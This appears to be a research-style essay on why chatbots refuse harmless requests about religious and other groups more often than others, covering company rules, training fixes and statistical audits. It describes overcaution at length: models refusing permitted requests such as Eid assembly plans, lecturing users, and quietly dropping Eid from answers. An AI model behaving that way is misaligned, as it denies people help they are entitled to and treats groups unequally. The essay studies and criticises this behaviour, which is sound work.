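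Avoidance can also prevent abuse. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that Facebook's failure to moderate posts contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Chatbots can write propaganda quickly and cheaply, though they don't spread posts as Facebook does. A developer might therefore accept that a chatbot will refuse some harmless requests about Muslims if it also refuses hateful ones.

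A company may also limit a product to its purpose. A bank's chatbot can decline to discuss the Trinity without insulting Christians, just as a bank clerk can. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives businesses that build on those models broad latitude to restrict them. OpenAI trusts that a business with overly restrictive rules will lose customers.

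The remaining argument is that refusing every religious question gives no faith an advantage. A chatbot that discusses religion has to describe disputes between and within faiths, and some believers will think it has taken the wrong side. Refusing every question also gives the company a simple rule that outsiders can check.

### When avoidance is defensible

The risk of error is a good reason to check an answer, but rarely a good reason to refuse the whole request. A chatbot can write a school assembly plan about Eid without quoting the Qur'an, and if it can't confirm the date, it can tell the teacher to check it. Refusing only the subjects on which a chatbot makes many mistakes would also affect groups unequally. A model trained mostly on English text may well be more accurate about Easter than about Eid, in which case the rule would allow questions about Easter but not Eid.

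Avoiding a subject to prevent abuse can silence the people it is meant to protect. Dai and colleagues also cite reports from marginalised people that platforms removed their posts about hate speech but left the hate speech up.

Uniform rules can also be unequal in practice. People in a majority seldom have to mention the trait that puts them there, so a rule against discussing that trait mostly affects other people. For example, a chatbot that declines all questions about sexual orientation will still answer a man who asks what to buy his wife for their anniversary, because nobody regards his question as being about sexual orientation, but it might not answer a woman who asks the same thing about her wife.

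OpenAI makes a broader objection in the Model Spec: "Refusing to discuss a polarizing topic or event is itself a form of agenda". This is convincing for a general assistant that will discuss almost anything else, but much less so for a bank's chatbot, which would decline to discuss religion for the same reason it would decline to discuss gardening: neither is related to banking.

The argument from purpose is the strongest, but it applies only to products with a narrow purpose. OpenAI's trust in competition also assumes that users can switch to another chatbot, which pupils can't do if their school provides only one.

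Avoidance therefore seems defensible when it meets three conditions:

- **The company announces it.** Users who know that a chatbot declines all religious questions have no reason to take a refusal as a comment on Islam.
- **It follows from the product's purpose.** A tax adviser can leave out religion more easily than a homework helper can, since schools teach it.
- **It applies equally to comparable groups.** The right comparison for Eid is Easter or Diwali, and the company needs to test what the chatbot does as well as what the rule says.

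The bank's chatbot can meet all three conditions. Google's 2024 ban on election questions met the first and, as far as anyone could tell, the third. The ban had little to do with the purpose of a general assistant, but it was easier to defend as a temporary measure because a wrong polling date can make someone miss their chance to vote. Zo met none of the conditions, and it chatted about church despite claiming to avoid religion.

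### OpenAI's rules

In February 2025, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and published a statement supporting "intellectual freedom". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes this as the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. Models were still not supposed to explain how to build a bomb, but OpenAI wanted them to answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. Dai and colleagues note that the statement came shortly after a change of US president. Political pressure may have contributed, but OpenAI could also have been responding to years of complaints about needless refusals.

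In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, under the heading "No topic is off limits", OpenAI tells its models never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Its summaries of those updates mention new guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, but no change to the rules on sensitive subjects.

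OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can override it. "No topic is off limits" has the lowest level, so a company that builds a school chatbot on an OpenAI model can tell it to avoid religion. The company has less freedom to bar only Islam. One rule that nobody can override requires models to apply the same standards across similar situations. In OpenAI's example, a proof by "Maria" must get the same mark as an identical proof by "Mike". But that rule is mainly about helping users make decisions, so it may not stop a company from barring one religion.

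Another rule that nobody can override is to assume good intentions. If a request is ambiguous, the model should choose a reasonable interpretation and not judge the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. Even when the model refuses to help with something illegal, it should not shame the user or condescend to them.

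OpenAI wants its models to withhold their opinions on moral and political questions by default. A model asked whether it believes in affirmative action can say it has no opinion and then set out the arguments on each side. It should still state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. On request, it can argue for one side or write a persuasive speech for a candidate. But it should not write a letter designed to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, because OpenAI prohibits political persuasion aimed at a particular group. A model that learned this rule badly might refuse any political question that mentions Black men.

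OpenAI prohibits hateful content about protected groups, but allows models to discuss it critically or for education, and to translate or classify hateful text that a user supplies.

By default, OpenAI's rules say that a model should not mislead users about what it can do, but a business can override this with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to deny knowing which model it runs on, and the chatbot does so. A school software company could presumably make its chatbot claim to know too little about Eid to help, although OpenAI warns that deceiving users in this way may break its separate usage policies.

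### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on general principles than the Model Spec does. Azar (2026) reported on 21 January, in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, that Anthropic uses the document directly in training to create examples and rank replies. The constitution applies to the general-access Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

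Anthropic considers it over-cautious for Claude to lecture people who haven't asked for moral advice or to assume bad intent on thin evidence. It wants Claude to behave on political subjects somewhat like a civil servant or mediator, who serves people on all sides. Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on contested issues such as abortion. This reticence applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like the answer.

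Both companies therefore reject topic avoidance as a default for a general assistant, and neither wants its models to presume bad intent. But these documents describe what the companies intend. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its rules usually describe behaviour it hopes to achieve within about three months, and that training can accidentally teach a model to break them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of compliance tests that OpenAI has published.

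The Oversight Board's results show how large the gap between a company's rules and its model's behavior can be. GPT-5.2 came out after the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, yet it often refused the Board's requests for protest flyers and satire, which seem well within what OpenAI says its models should write.

### Neutrality in US government contracts

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". As Dai and colleagues describe the policy, the federal government should buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The order directs suppliers not to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should write these principles into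 their contracts.

The order governs what agencies buy, so it does not directly regulate the chatbots the public uses. It could still affect them, because a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

The order could reduce refusals or increase them. A model that declines to discuss the history of slavery isn't seeking the truth, so the order gives suppliers a reason to answer factual questions. But a supplier that fears losing a contract over one badly phrased answer about race or gender might decide that saying less is safer. The order makes this more likely by naming one side's ideas as dogma, which suggests that officials will look harder for bias toward that side. Chinese law creates a similar but much stronger incentive to say less.

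### Training on harmless and paired examples

A written rule affects a model's answers only after a developer trains the model to follow it. The simplest method is to add harmless requests that name groups to the training data, each with a full answer. This weakens the link between a group's name and refusal.

Suppose a developer's safety examples include 900 hateful and 100 harmless requests about Muslims, but 100 hateful and 900 harmless requests about Christians. The word "Muslim" then predicts a refusal 90% of the time, and "Christian" 10%. Without discarding any examples of hate, the developer can bring both to 10% by adding 8,000 harmless requests about Muslims, so that only 900 of the 9,000 examples about them are hateful.

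In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google studied a classifier that scored online comments for toxicity and had learned to treat words such as "gay" as signs of abuse. They added harmless Wikipedia text containing such words to its training data. False alarm rates then differed less between identity terms, and the classifier's overall accuracy stayed about the same.

The added requests should closely resemble the ones the model wrongly refuses. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, adding ordinary harmless requests helped only partly, and the model still refused most of the harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. Adding requests for Eid biscuit recipes, even a thousand of them, might do little to help a teacher who asks how to answer pupils' questions about terrorism.

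Developers can also train a model with paired examples, by writing a request, swapping in the names of other groups, and training the model to make the same decision about whether to help each time. The model should plan assemblies for Eid, Easter and Diwali, though the plans will differ because the festivals do. It should refuse to write a leaflet against Muslim, Christian or Hindu teachers. Developers can also vary the religion of the person asking. A Muslim, a Christian and someone who mentions no religion should all get the lesson on fractions.

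A developer can also penalise a model directly for treating the two halves of a pair differently. Sahaj Garg and colleagues did this in 2019, again with a toxicity classifier, and its scores then varied less when they changed the identity mentioned in a comment. These experiments are the most direct evidence that training can reduce disparities between groups, but they involved classifiers. There seems to be little published evidence on whether the same methods equalise a chatbot's refusals.

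### Penalties for over-refusal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, gets a score for each, and learns to write replies that score better. If only unsafe replies lose points, the model can always avoid losing points by refusing. The developer can change this by also deducting points when the model refuses a harmless request.

The size of the penalty for complying with a hateful request determines how cautious the model becomes. For example, a model might gain 1 point for answering a harmless request or refusing a hateful one, and lose 5 for complying with a hateful one.

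| Points lost for refusing a harmless request | The model scores best by refusing when the chance that a request is hateful exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 40% |

Suppose the model wrongly estimates a 20% chance that a request for an Eid assembly is hateful. With no penalty it refuses, and with a penalty of 1 it helps. But its estimates may still be wrong. If it puts the chance of hate at 30% for a letter about parking outside a mosque, it might still refuse to draft that letter but help with the same one about a church. The penalty can therefore remove the most obvious refusals and leave the suspicion behind them in place.

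User ratings can't replace these penalties. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred full compliance even when playing someone with a bad motive, so a model trained only to please its users would learn to help with hateful requests.

### Safe completions

Older safety training taught models to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which focuses on whether the reply is safe rather than on sorting the request. The model gives whatever help it safely can and withholds only the harmful part.

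In the first of two training stages, the developers give a reasoning model a prompt with the relevant safety policy and have it work through the policy before answering. Another model discards unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone. It learns to answer harmless requests directly, give general guidance on restricted subjects, and decline politely with a reason and an alternative when it can't safely help at all.

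In the second stage, the model writes its own replies. One scoring model rates each reply's safety from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is the two scores multiplied together:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is zero for a dangerous reply, even a helpful one. It also penalizes over-refusal, because a safe but useless refusal scores very low. A refusal can still get a reasonable score if it includes an explanation and a constructive alternative.

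Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts covering illegal activity, erotic content, hate and private information. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training. The version trained on safe completions was about as safe as the other on harmless and malicious prompts, and safer on ambiguous ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, but the gain on harmless prompts was small.

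GPT-5's reasoning model also gave safe replies more often than o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. The difference was 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the models differed in many other ways. In a separate test on requests about illegal activity, people found GPT-5's reply more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time.

These results show that safety training can make deserved refusals more useful without making a model less safe. They provide much less evidence about undeserved refusals, where the improvement was small, and none about disparities, because Yuan and colleagues break down their results by intent and type of harm, not by group.

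The method could even introduce a new disparity if the safety scorer is biased. In the invented scores below, a fair scorer gives the Eid plan full marks for safety, while a biased one gives the plan 0.7 because it rates any mention of Islam as slightly risky. Both scorers give every other reply full marks.

| Reply to the teacher | Helpfulness | Reward with a fair scorer | Reward with a biased scorer |
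|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Eid plan | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Plan for "spring celebrations" that leaves out Eid | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Refusal that offers an alternative | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the biased scorer, the model learns to leave out Eid, and an auditor who counted refusals would find none. This worry is realistic because Proebsting and colleagues found a similar bias in commercial moderation services. Developers who use safe completions should therefore check whether the safety scorer gives the same score to equivalent replies about different groups.

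### Grading the wording

Most safety training scores whether a model refuses, and sometimes how helpful the refusal is. Neither score necessarily discourages blaming the user. On the helpfulness scale Yuan and colleagues used, a bare refusal gets 1 point out of 4, while a reply that gives no direct help but offers safety education or explains the risks gets 2. A lecture on the sensitivity of religious assemblies could therefore score higher than "I can't help with that", although it would be more insulting.

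*You Shouldn't Have Asked* suggests that training could target the reason a model gives for refusing and the remarks around it. A developer could score this wording separately, using a second model to deduct points from refusals that accuse the user or describe a group as the problem. The second model could also swap in another group's name and check that the refusal still makes sense.

Automatic grading is useful for part of this. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, GPT-5.5's labels matched people's in 91% of refusals on whether the reply condemned the request, and in 96% on whether it stated a general moral principle. Its labels were less reliable on subtle moralising, so a model trained against such a grader might replace open criticism with gentler criticism that the grader misses. None of the paper's labels covers whether a refusal links a group to danger, so developers would have to write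 and test a label for that themselves.

Developers can also change the wording of refusals after training a model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, to steer refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. The method deliberately leaves the model's decisions about what to refuse unchanged. This is sensible when a request should be refused, but if the model wrongly refused to plan an Eid assembly, the teacher who asked would get a more gracious refusal instead of a plan.

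### Fewer refusals and equal refusals

A developer who makes a model less cautious will usually let some more hateful text through. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10,000 requests that mention Muslims, 200 of them hateful. A strict version refuses 10% of the harmless requests and 95% of the hateful ones, so it wrongly refuses 980 requests and complies with 10 hateful ones. A looser version refuses 2% of the harmless requests and 85% of the hateful ones, so it wrongly refuses 196 requests and complies with 30 hateful ones.

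The looser version helps 784 more people and produces 20 more pieces of hateful text, or about 39 good answers for each hateful one. That seems worthwhile if the hateful text is a crude joke the user could have written unaided, but it may not be if the text is a polished pamphlet inciting violence. Developers can reasonably be stricter about the pamphlet, as long as they are equally strict whichever group the text attacks.

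The trade-off applies mainly to making a given model more or less cautious. The safe-completion results suggest that a model that is better at telling hate from ordinary interest can reduce both over-refusals and harmful replies. Al Hasan and Biswas found no correlation between the two, which suggests the same.

Equal refusal rates are a poor target on their own because a developer can reach them by making the service worse. The invented figures below are for harmless requests.

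| What the developer does | Refusals about Muslims | Refusals about Christians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Refuses more requests about Christians | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Trains on harmless and paired examples | 3% | 1% | 2 points |

The last option gives both groups the best service in the table, but it ranks below refusing everything if the gap is the only measure. A better target is the refusal rate for whichever group fares worst, which falls from 10% to 3%. The developer also needs to limit how often the model complies with hateful requests about each group, or the model could meet the target by answering everything. The remaining two-point gap would still deserve attention because it could reflect a milder form of the same suspicion.

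### Two replies rewritten

A good reply to the teacher who asked for a twenty-minute Eid assembly for ten-year-olds would read something like this:

> Here's a plan for Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of Ramadan. If you meant Eid al-Adha, I can change the story.
>
> - **Welcome (3 minutes).** The children learn the greeting "Eid Mubarak" ("blessed Eid") and hear that many Muslims have spent the past month fasting from dawn to sunset.
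> - **Story (7 minutes).** Amina wakes early, puts on new clothes and goes to prayers with her family. On the way home she takes a plate of biscuits to a neighbour who lives alone.
> - **Song (4 minutes).** The children sing a song they already know about friendship or giving.
> - **Question (4 minutes).** In pairs, the children discuss "What could you share with someone this week?"
> - **Close (2 minutes).** Everyone quietly thinks of a person they'd like to thank.
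>
> The date depends on the new moon, so local families or a mosque can confirm it.

This reply has no warning about religious content. Because "Eid" is ambiguous, it makes a sensible guess and states it, so the teacher doesn't have to answer questions first. It also quotes no scripture and tells the teacher which fact to check, which reduces the risk of error without avoiding the subject. The teacher who asked about Easter should get an equally complete plan.

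Now suppose someone asks for a leaflet arguing that Muslims should not be allowed to teach. A poor refusal would be "I can't discuss Islam because it's a sensitive and potentially harmful topic." It withholds the leaflet, but it blames the religion for what the user wanted to do to its members. A better one would be:

> I won't write a leaflet calling for people to be barred from teaching because of their religion. If you're worried about something a particular teacher has done, I can help you write to the school. I can also explain the law on religious discrimination in employment.

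In this refusal, the chatbot objects to the exclusion, and its wording would need no changes if the leaflet were about Christians. It does not call the user a bigot, and it offers a way to raise a genuine complaint about a teacher's conduct. The alternative it offers matters as much as its reason for refusing, because a chatbot that offered to discuss "concerns about Islam in schools" would accept the leaflet's premise even as it declined to write it.

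## How to audit refusals for unequal treatment

A developer that trains a model to treat groups equally needs an audit to check whether the training worked. Many bias audits can't show this because auditors discard refusals before scoring the replies, usually on the grounds that "I can't assist with that request" contains nothing to score. Kashif and colleagues examined what auditors lose by discarding refusals.

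### What bias audits miss

Researchers gave three small open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) prompts about Americans and North Koreans with current or past mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person or working with them. The other asked what to do in a practical case, such as a request for housing assistance. Only Llama refused any prompts. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the second set, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

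An audit that discarded refusals would have lost all 154 of these replies, so Kashif and colleagues put them back and scored everything with seven tools: two dictionaries of biased or hurtful words, a toxicity classifier, and four language models acting as judges. None of the tools identified the gap in refusals. Some flagged nearly every reply or none. The others mostly rated refusals as unbiased, so including the refusals made North Koreans look better treated. In the first set, the Llama judge flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans when refusals were left out, and 2.03 times as often when they were included.

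Counting refusals as unbiased replies can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 requests about each of two groups, and refuses 70 about group A and 30 about group B. A judge finds bias in 12 of the 30 answers about A (40%) and 14 of the 70 about B (20%). If the auditor counts the refusals as unbiased replies, the rates fall to 12% for A and 14% for B. Group A then appears to be treated slightly better, even though the chatbot answered fewer requests about it and a larger share of those answers were biased.

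One of the dictionaries, HurtLex, seemed to detect the gap only because it lists "can" as a hurtful word. The software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal counted as hurtful. When the researchers removed "can" from the dictionary, the effect disappeared.

To find a disparity in refusals, an auditor has to count the refusals for each group and compare them. Even a better judge could not detect the disparity by scoring one reply at a time, because a polite refusal reads the same whether the model refuses both groups equally or one twice as often. The judge could mark every refusal as harmful, but its totals would then mix refusals with biased answers. The Llama judge described ten of the refusals as unequal service, but it gave the same reasoning for refusals about Americans.

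The refusal rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, only one of them refused, and the 60 replies per nationality came from 30 prompts in two versions each. Half of the practical prompts asked about declining to help the person, and a model might have good reason to refuse those. But an audit that discards refusals will miss any disparity in them, regardless of the model's size or age.

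Some fairness tests treat a refusal as the fair answer. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this creates a false sense of fairness. The researchers cite a study in which GPT-4 declined 98% of the questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes that lets models answer "unknown". "Unknown" is often the right answer, because many of the questions don't contain enough information to choose between two people. But a model could score well on such questions and still refuse to plan an Eid assembly. Himelstein and colleagues also found that every model family they tested favoured some groups over others when its models answered questions they had initially refused.

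Kashif and colleagues recommend a two-channel audit, which reports each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers the model gives. Both measures are necessary because a chatbot could refuse half of all requests for Eid plans and write excellent plans for the rest, or refuse none and fill the plans with stereotypes.

### Choosing comparable prompts

As well as harmless prompts, an audit needs hateful ones, or a model could pass by answering everything. Al Hasan and Biswas define over-refusal and harmful compliance as conditional probabilities:

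over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe reply | hateful prompt)

Auditors should calculate both rates for each group using paired prompts, which can vary either the group named or the identity of the asker.

Two prompts that differ by only one word may still not be comparable. "Why are people afraid of Muslims?" refers to a prejudice that is widespread in many Western countries, while "Why are people afraid of Christians?" might puzzle readers there. Requests to decorate a classroom for Eid and for Easter are much more closely matched. Auditors can ask people who know each group to check the prompts, have other people rate how natural and how risky each version sounds, and then drop pairs with very different ratings.

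Auditors can also use more than one comparison. If a chatbot refuses requests about Eid more often than requests about Easter, Diwali, Passover and a school sports day, an oddity in the Easter prompts can't explain the difference. Auditors can also test two names for the same group, as Khorramrouz and Levy did with "Jews" and "Jewish people". If changing only the name moves the refusal rate by three percentage points, a three-point gap between two religions is little evidence of unequal treatment.

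### Classifying the replies

Auditors should record full answers, partial refusals, full refusals and filter error messages separately. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, Gemma and Mistral never refused, so a count of refusals would show no difference between nationalities. But they opened 10 of 120 replies about Americans with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 1 of 120 about North Koreans. Auditors also need to read some of the replies that look like full answers, to catch any that replace Eid with "spring celebrations" without telling the user.

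Software that finds refusals can make mistakes that affect one group more than another. The original search missed twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because they contained a curly apostrophe in "can't" and it looked only for a straight one. Without a correction, the ratio for the practical prompts would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. In the first set, the search also counted four real answers as refusals, all about North Koreans. An auditor should therefore check a random sample of replies for each group by hand, including some that the software did not flag.

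Khorramrouz and Levy searched for stock phrases and identified about 72% of the replies in their study as full refusals. They then had each model classify its own remaining replies. It seems safer to have a different model classify them, in case a model tends to overlook its own disclaimers.

### Measuring the gap

There are two common ways to compare the refusal rates for groups A and B:

difference = rate for A − rate for B

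ratio = rate for A ÷ rate for B

These can rank the same results differently, as Llama's refusals show.

| Prompts | Refused about North Koreans | Refused about Americans | Difference | Ratio of refusals | Ratio of answers (Americans to North Koreans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | 72% | 33% | 38 points | 2.15 | 2.4 |
| What to do in a practical case | 97% | 55% | 42 points | 1.76 | 13.5 |

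Llama answered 27 of the practical prompts about Americans and only two about North Koreans, so a user asking about a North Korean had almost no chance of an answer. Yet by the ratio of refusals, Llama was less unequal on these prompts. When refusals are rare, the ratio can instead exaggerate inequality. Refusal rates of 0.2% and 0.1% have a ratio of 2, but they differ by only one refusal in 1,000 requests. Auditors should publish the underlying rates so that readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference.

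### Testing whether the gap is due to chance

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 pairs of harmless requests that differ only in the festival they mention, with these invented results:

| | Answers on Easter | Refuses on Easter |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers on Eid** | 950 | 10 |
| **Refuses on Eid** | 30 | 10 |

The chatbot refused 4% of requests about Eid and 2% of those about Easter. It treated both festivals the same way in 960 pairs of requests, so only the other 40 pairs can show whether it treats one worse. McNemar's test checks whether those 40 split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin, as they should if the chatbot favours neither festival. It refused only the Eid request in 30 of them and only the Easter request in 10. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

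A standard test that ignored the pairing would give a probability of about 0.9%, which is weaker evidence from the same data. Khorramrouz and Levy used such a test, the chi-square test, and found no significant difference between genders for GPT-4o, but a paired test might have found one.

The audit also has to be large enough. When the two groups' prompts are independent, the number needed for each group is roughly:

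n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true refusal rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 4% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per group. The required number of prompts rises quickly as refusals become rarer.

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Prompts needed per group |
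|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |
| 0.6% and 0.3% | about 7,800 |

Pairing can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the results followed the pattern in the Eid and Easter example, about 780 pairs would be enough to tell 4% from 2%. Comparing many groups requires more prompts. Ten religions make 45 comparisons, and at the 5% level about two of them would look significant by chance even if the model treated every religion alike. Dividing the 5% threshold by 45 guards against this, but it raises the requirement from 1,140 independent prompts per group to about 2,440.

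Sending the same prompt many times is no substitute for writing more prompts, because a chatbot's replies to one prompt tend to be alike. If an auditor sends each prompt *m* times, and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, the replies are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number = total replies ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If an audit sends 100 prompts 12 times each and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 replies provide only about as much information as 185 independent ones. A few repeats are still useful because they show whether the chatbot always refuses a prompt or only sometimes does. Al Hasan and Biswas avoided variation between repeats by setting their models to always choose the most likely next word. This makes an audit easier to reproduce, but users of a deployed chatbot may see more varied replies.

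The analysis should also keep replies to the same prompt together. Kashif and colleagues did this by drawing prompts at random from their own data, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ratio 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.52 to 3.31, so the gap in their first set is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

### Recording how refusals sound

Counting refusals doesn't distinguish "I can't help with that" from "Islamic content may promote violence." Auditors should also record the reason for each refusal, whether it criticises the user, and whether it links a group to danger. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* provides categories for the first two. Two researchers independently used them to label 100 replies and agreed on the reason for every refusal.

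Reporting accusing refusals as a share of all prompts is better than reporting them as a share of refusals. Suppose a chatbot refuses 46 of 1,140 requests about Eid and 23 of 1,140 about Easter, and about half of the refusals in each group call the festival divisive. The share of refusals that accuse is about the same for both festivals, but people asking about Eid received about twice as many accusations. Accusing refusals are also few, so an audit big enough to compare refusal rates may be too small to compare tone.

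Members of the groups concerned should also rate the wording. The audits described so far have mostly relied on researchers, hired annotators or software, which may miss an insult that a Muslim reader would notice. Each refusal needs several raters, because people from the same community often disagree, as the research on reclaimed slurs found. Raters could first see the refusal about Eid alone and then next to the chatbot's answer about Easter, since the comparison might change their view. They should say what the refusal implies about Muslims as well as whether they liked it.

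### Repeating the audit

An audit describes a chatbot only as it was on the day of the test. Dai and colleagues detected unannounced changes because their system sent the same requests every two weeks. Auditors should save every prompt and reply with the date, the model version, the country, and any system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot).

Auditors should also record the state of the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more cautiously when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. The company describes this as a precaution for information with both harmless and dangerous uses, so it may not affect questions about religion. Still, an auditor who sends hundreds of hateful prompts from one account might get it flagged and mistake the extra caution for the chatbot's normal behaviour. Sending harmless and hateful prompts from separate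 accounts, in random order, would reduce this risk.

### What developers publish

Much of what developers publish about unequal treatment concerns politics. Business risk may be one reason. Fortune (2025) describes the US government's purchasing rules and accusations of bias as risks for AI companies.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. The broad subject areas include "Culture and identity", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. A grader model scores the replies for five kinds of bias, including refusals to discuss politics without a valid reason. OpenAI calls such refusals rare, but its scores, which run from 0 to 1, are not refusal rates.

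OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies, including those about recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one reply in 1,000 concerned a contested political subject, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports refusal rates from a test in which six models received 1,350 pairs of requests on American political topics, each pair written from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% and Llama 4 refused 9%, while Grok 4 refused almost none. But each figure combines both sides, so a model that refused 6% of conservative requests and no liberal ones would also have a rate of 3%.

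Anthropic's separate even-handedness score, 94% for Sonnet 4.5 and 66% for Llama 4, should reflect some of that difference. It measures whether a model helps both sides equally well, so it combines refusals with differences in depth and evidence. Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own, though GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time. Anthropic has published the prompts and the grader's instructions, so outsiders could calculate a refusal rate for each side. There are enough prompt pairs to distinguish a 4% refusal rate from a 2% rate if the pairs are independent, but they probably aren't, because they cover only 150 topics.

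Developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports how often several models refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Without a system prompt | On Claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
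| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

These rates are very low. The 0% result rules out a disparity on the prompts Anthropic used, since the model refused none of them. The rates on Claude.ai do not rule one out. If 1% of the prompts concerned Muslims and Fable 5.1 refused a fifth of those, that would add only 0.2 percentage points to the total. Anthropic also ran these tests without some of its production safeguards, so they would not show whether a separate classifier blocked harmless questions about Islam.

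None of these refusal figures is broken down by religion or other identity. The prompts for the September system card cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, but the over-refusal table combines them all. The card also includes results from BBQ, which compares identity groups, but BBQ scores don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary requests about those groups. Developers could add a breakdown with little work by labelling the prompts that mention a group and calculating a refusal rate for each group. They might also have to write more prompts, since a set designed around policy areas may contain only a few about any one religion.

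### When unequal rates are justified

An unequal refusal rate on harmless prompts can be justified if the developer can name a relevant difference between the requests and the model applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose one person asks whether a diabetic parent can safely fast for Ramadan, and another asks the same about Lent. The Ramadan fast rules out food and water from dawn to sunset, while people often observe Lent by giving up particular foods. A chatbot could reasonably be more cautious about the first question. It should then be just as cautious about a non-religious fast without water, and it should still suggest a recipe for the evening meal during Ramadan if asked.

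Auditors can test other explanations in the same way. Kashif and colleagues warn that Llama may have refused prompts about North Koreans because of international sanctions rather than nationality itself. If so, Llama should also refuse similar prompts about people from other heavily sanctioned countries, but usually answer when the North Korean is a refugee living in Seoul. Even if sanctions do explain the refusals, they are a poor reason not to discuss working alongside a North Korean colleague.

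Finding the cause of unequal refusals does not always justify them. A developer might find that its chatbot refuses requests about Eid because the training data contained more abuse of Muslims than of Christians. That would help the developer fix the problem, but it would not justify refusing a teacher who wants to plan an Eid assembly.
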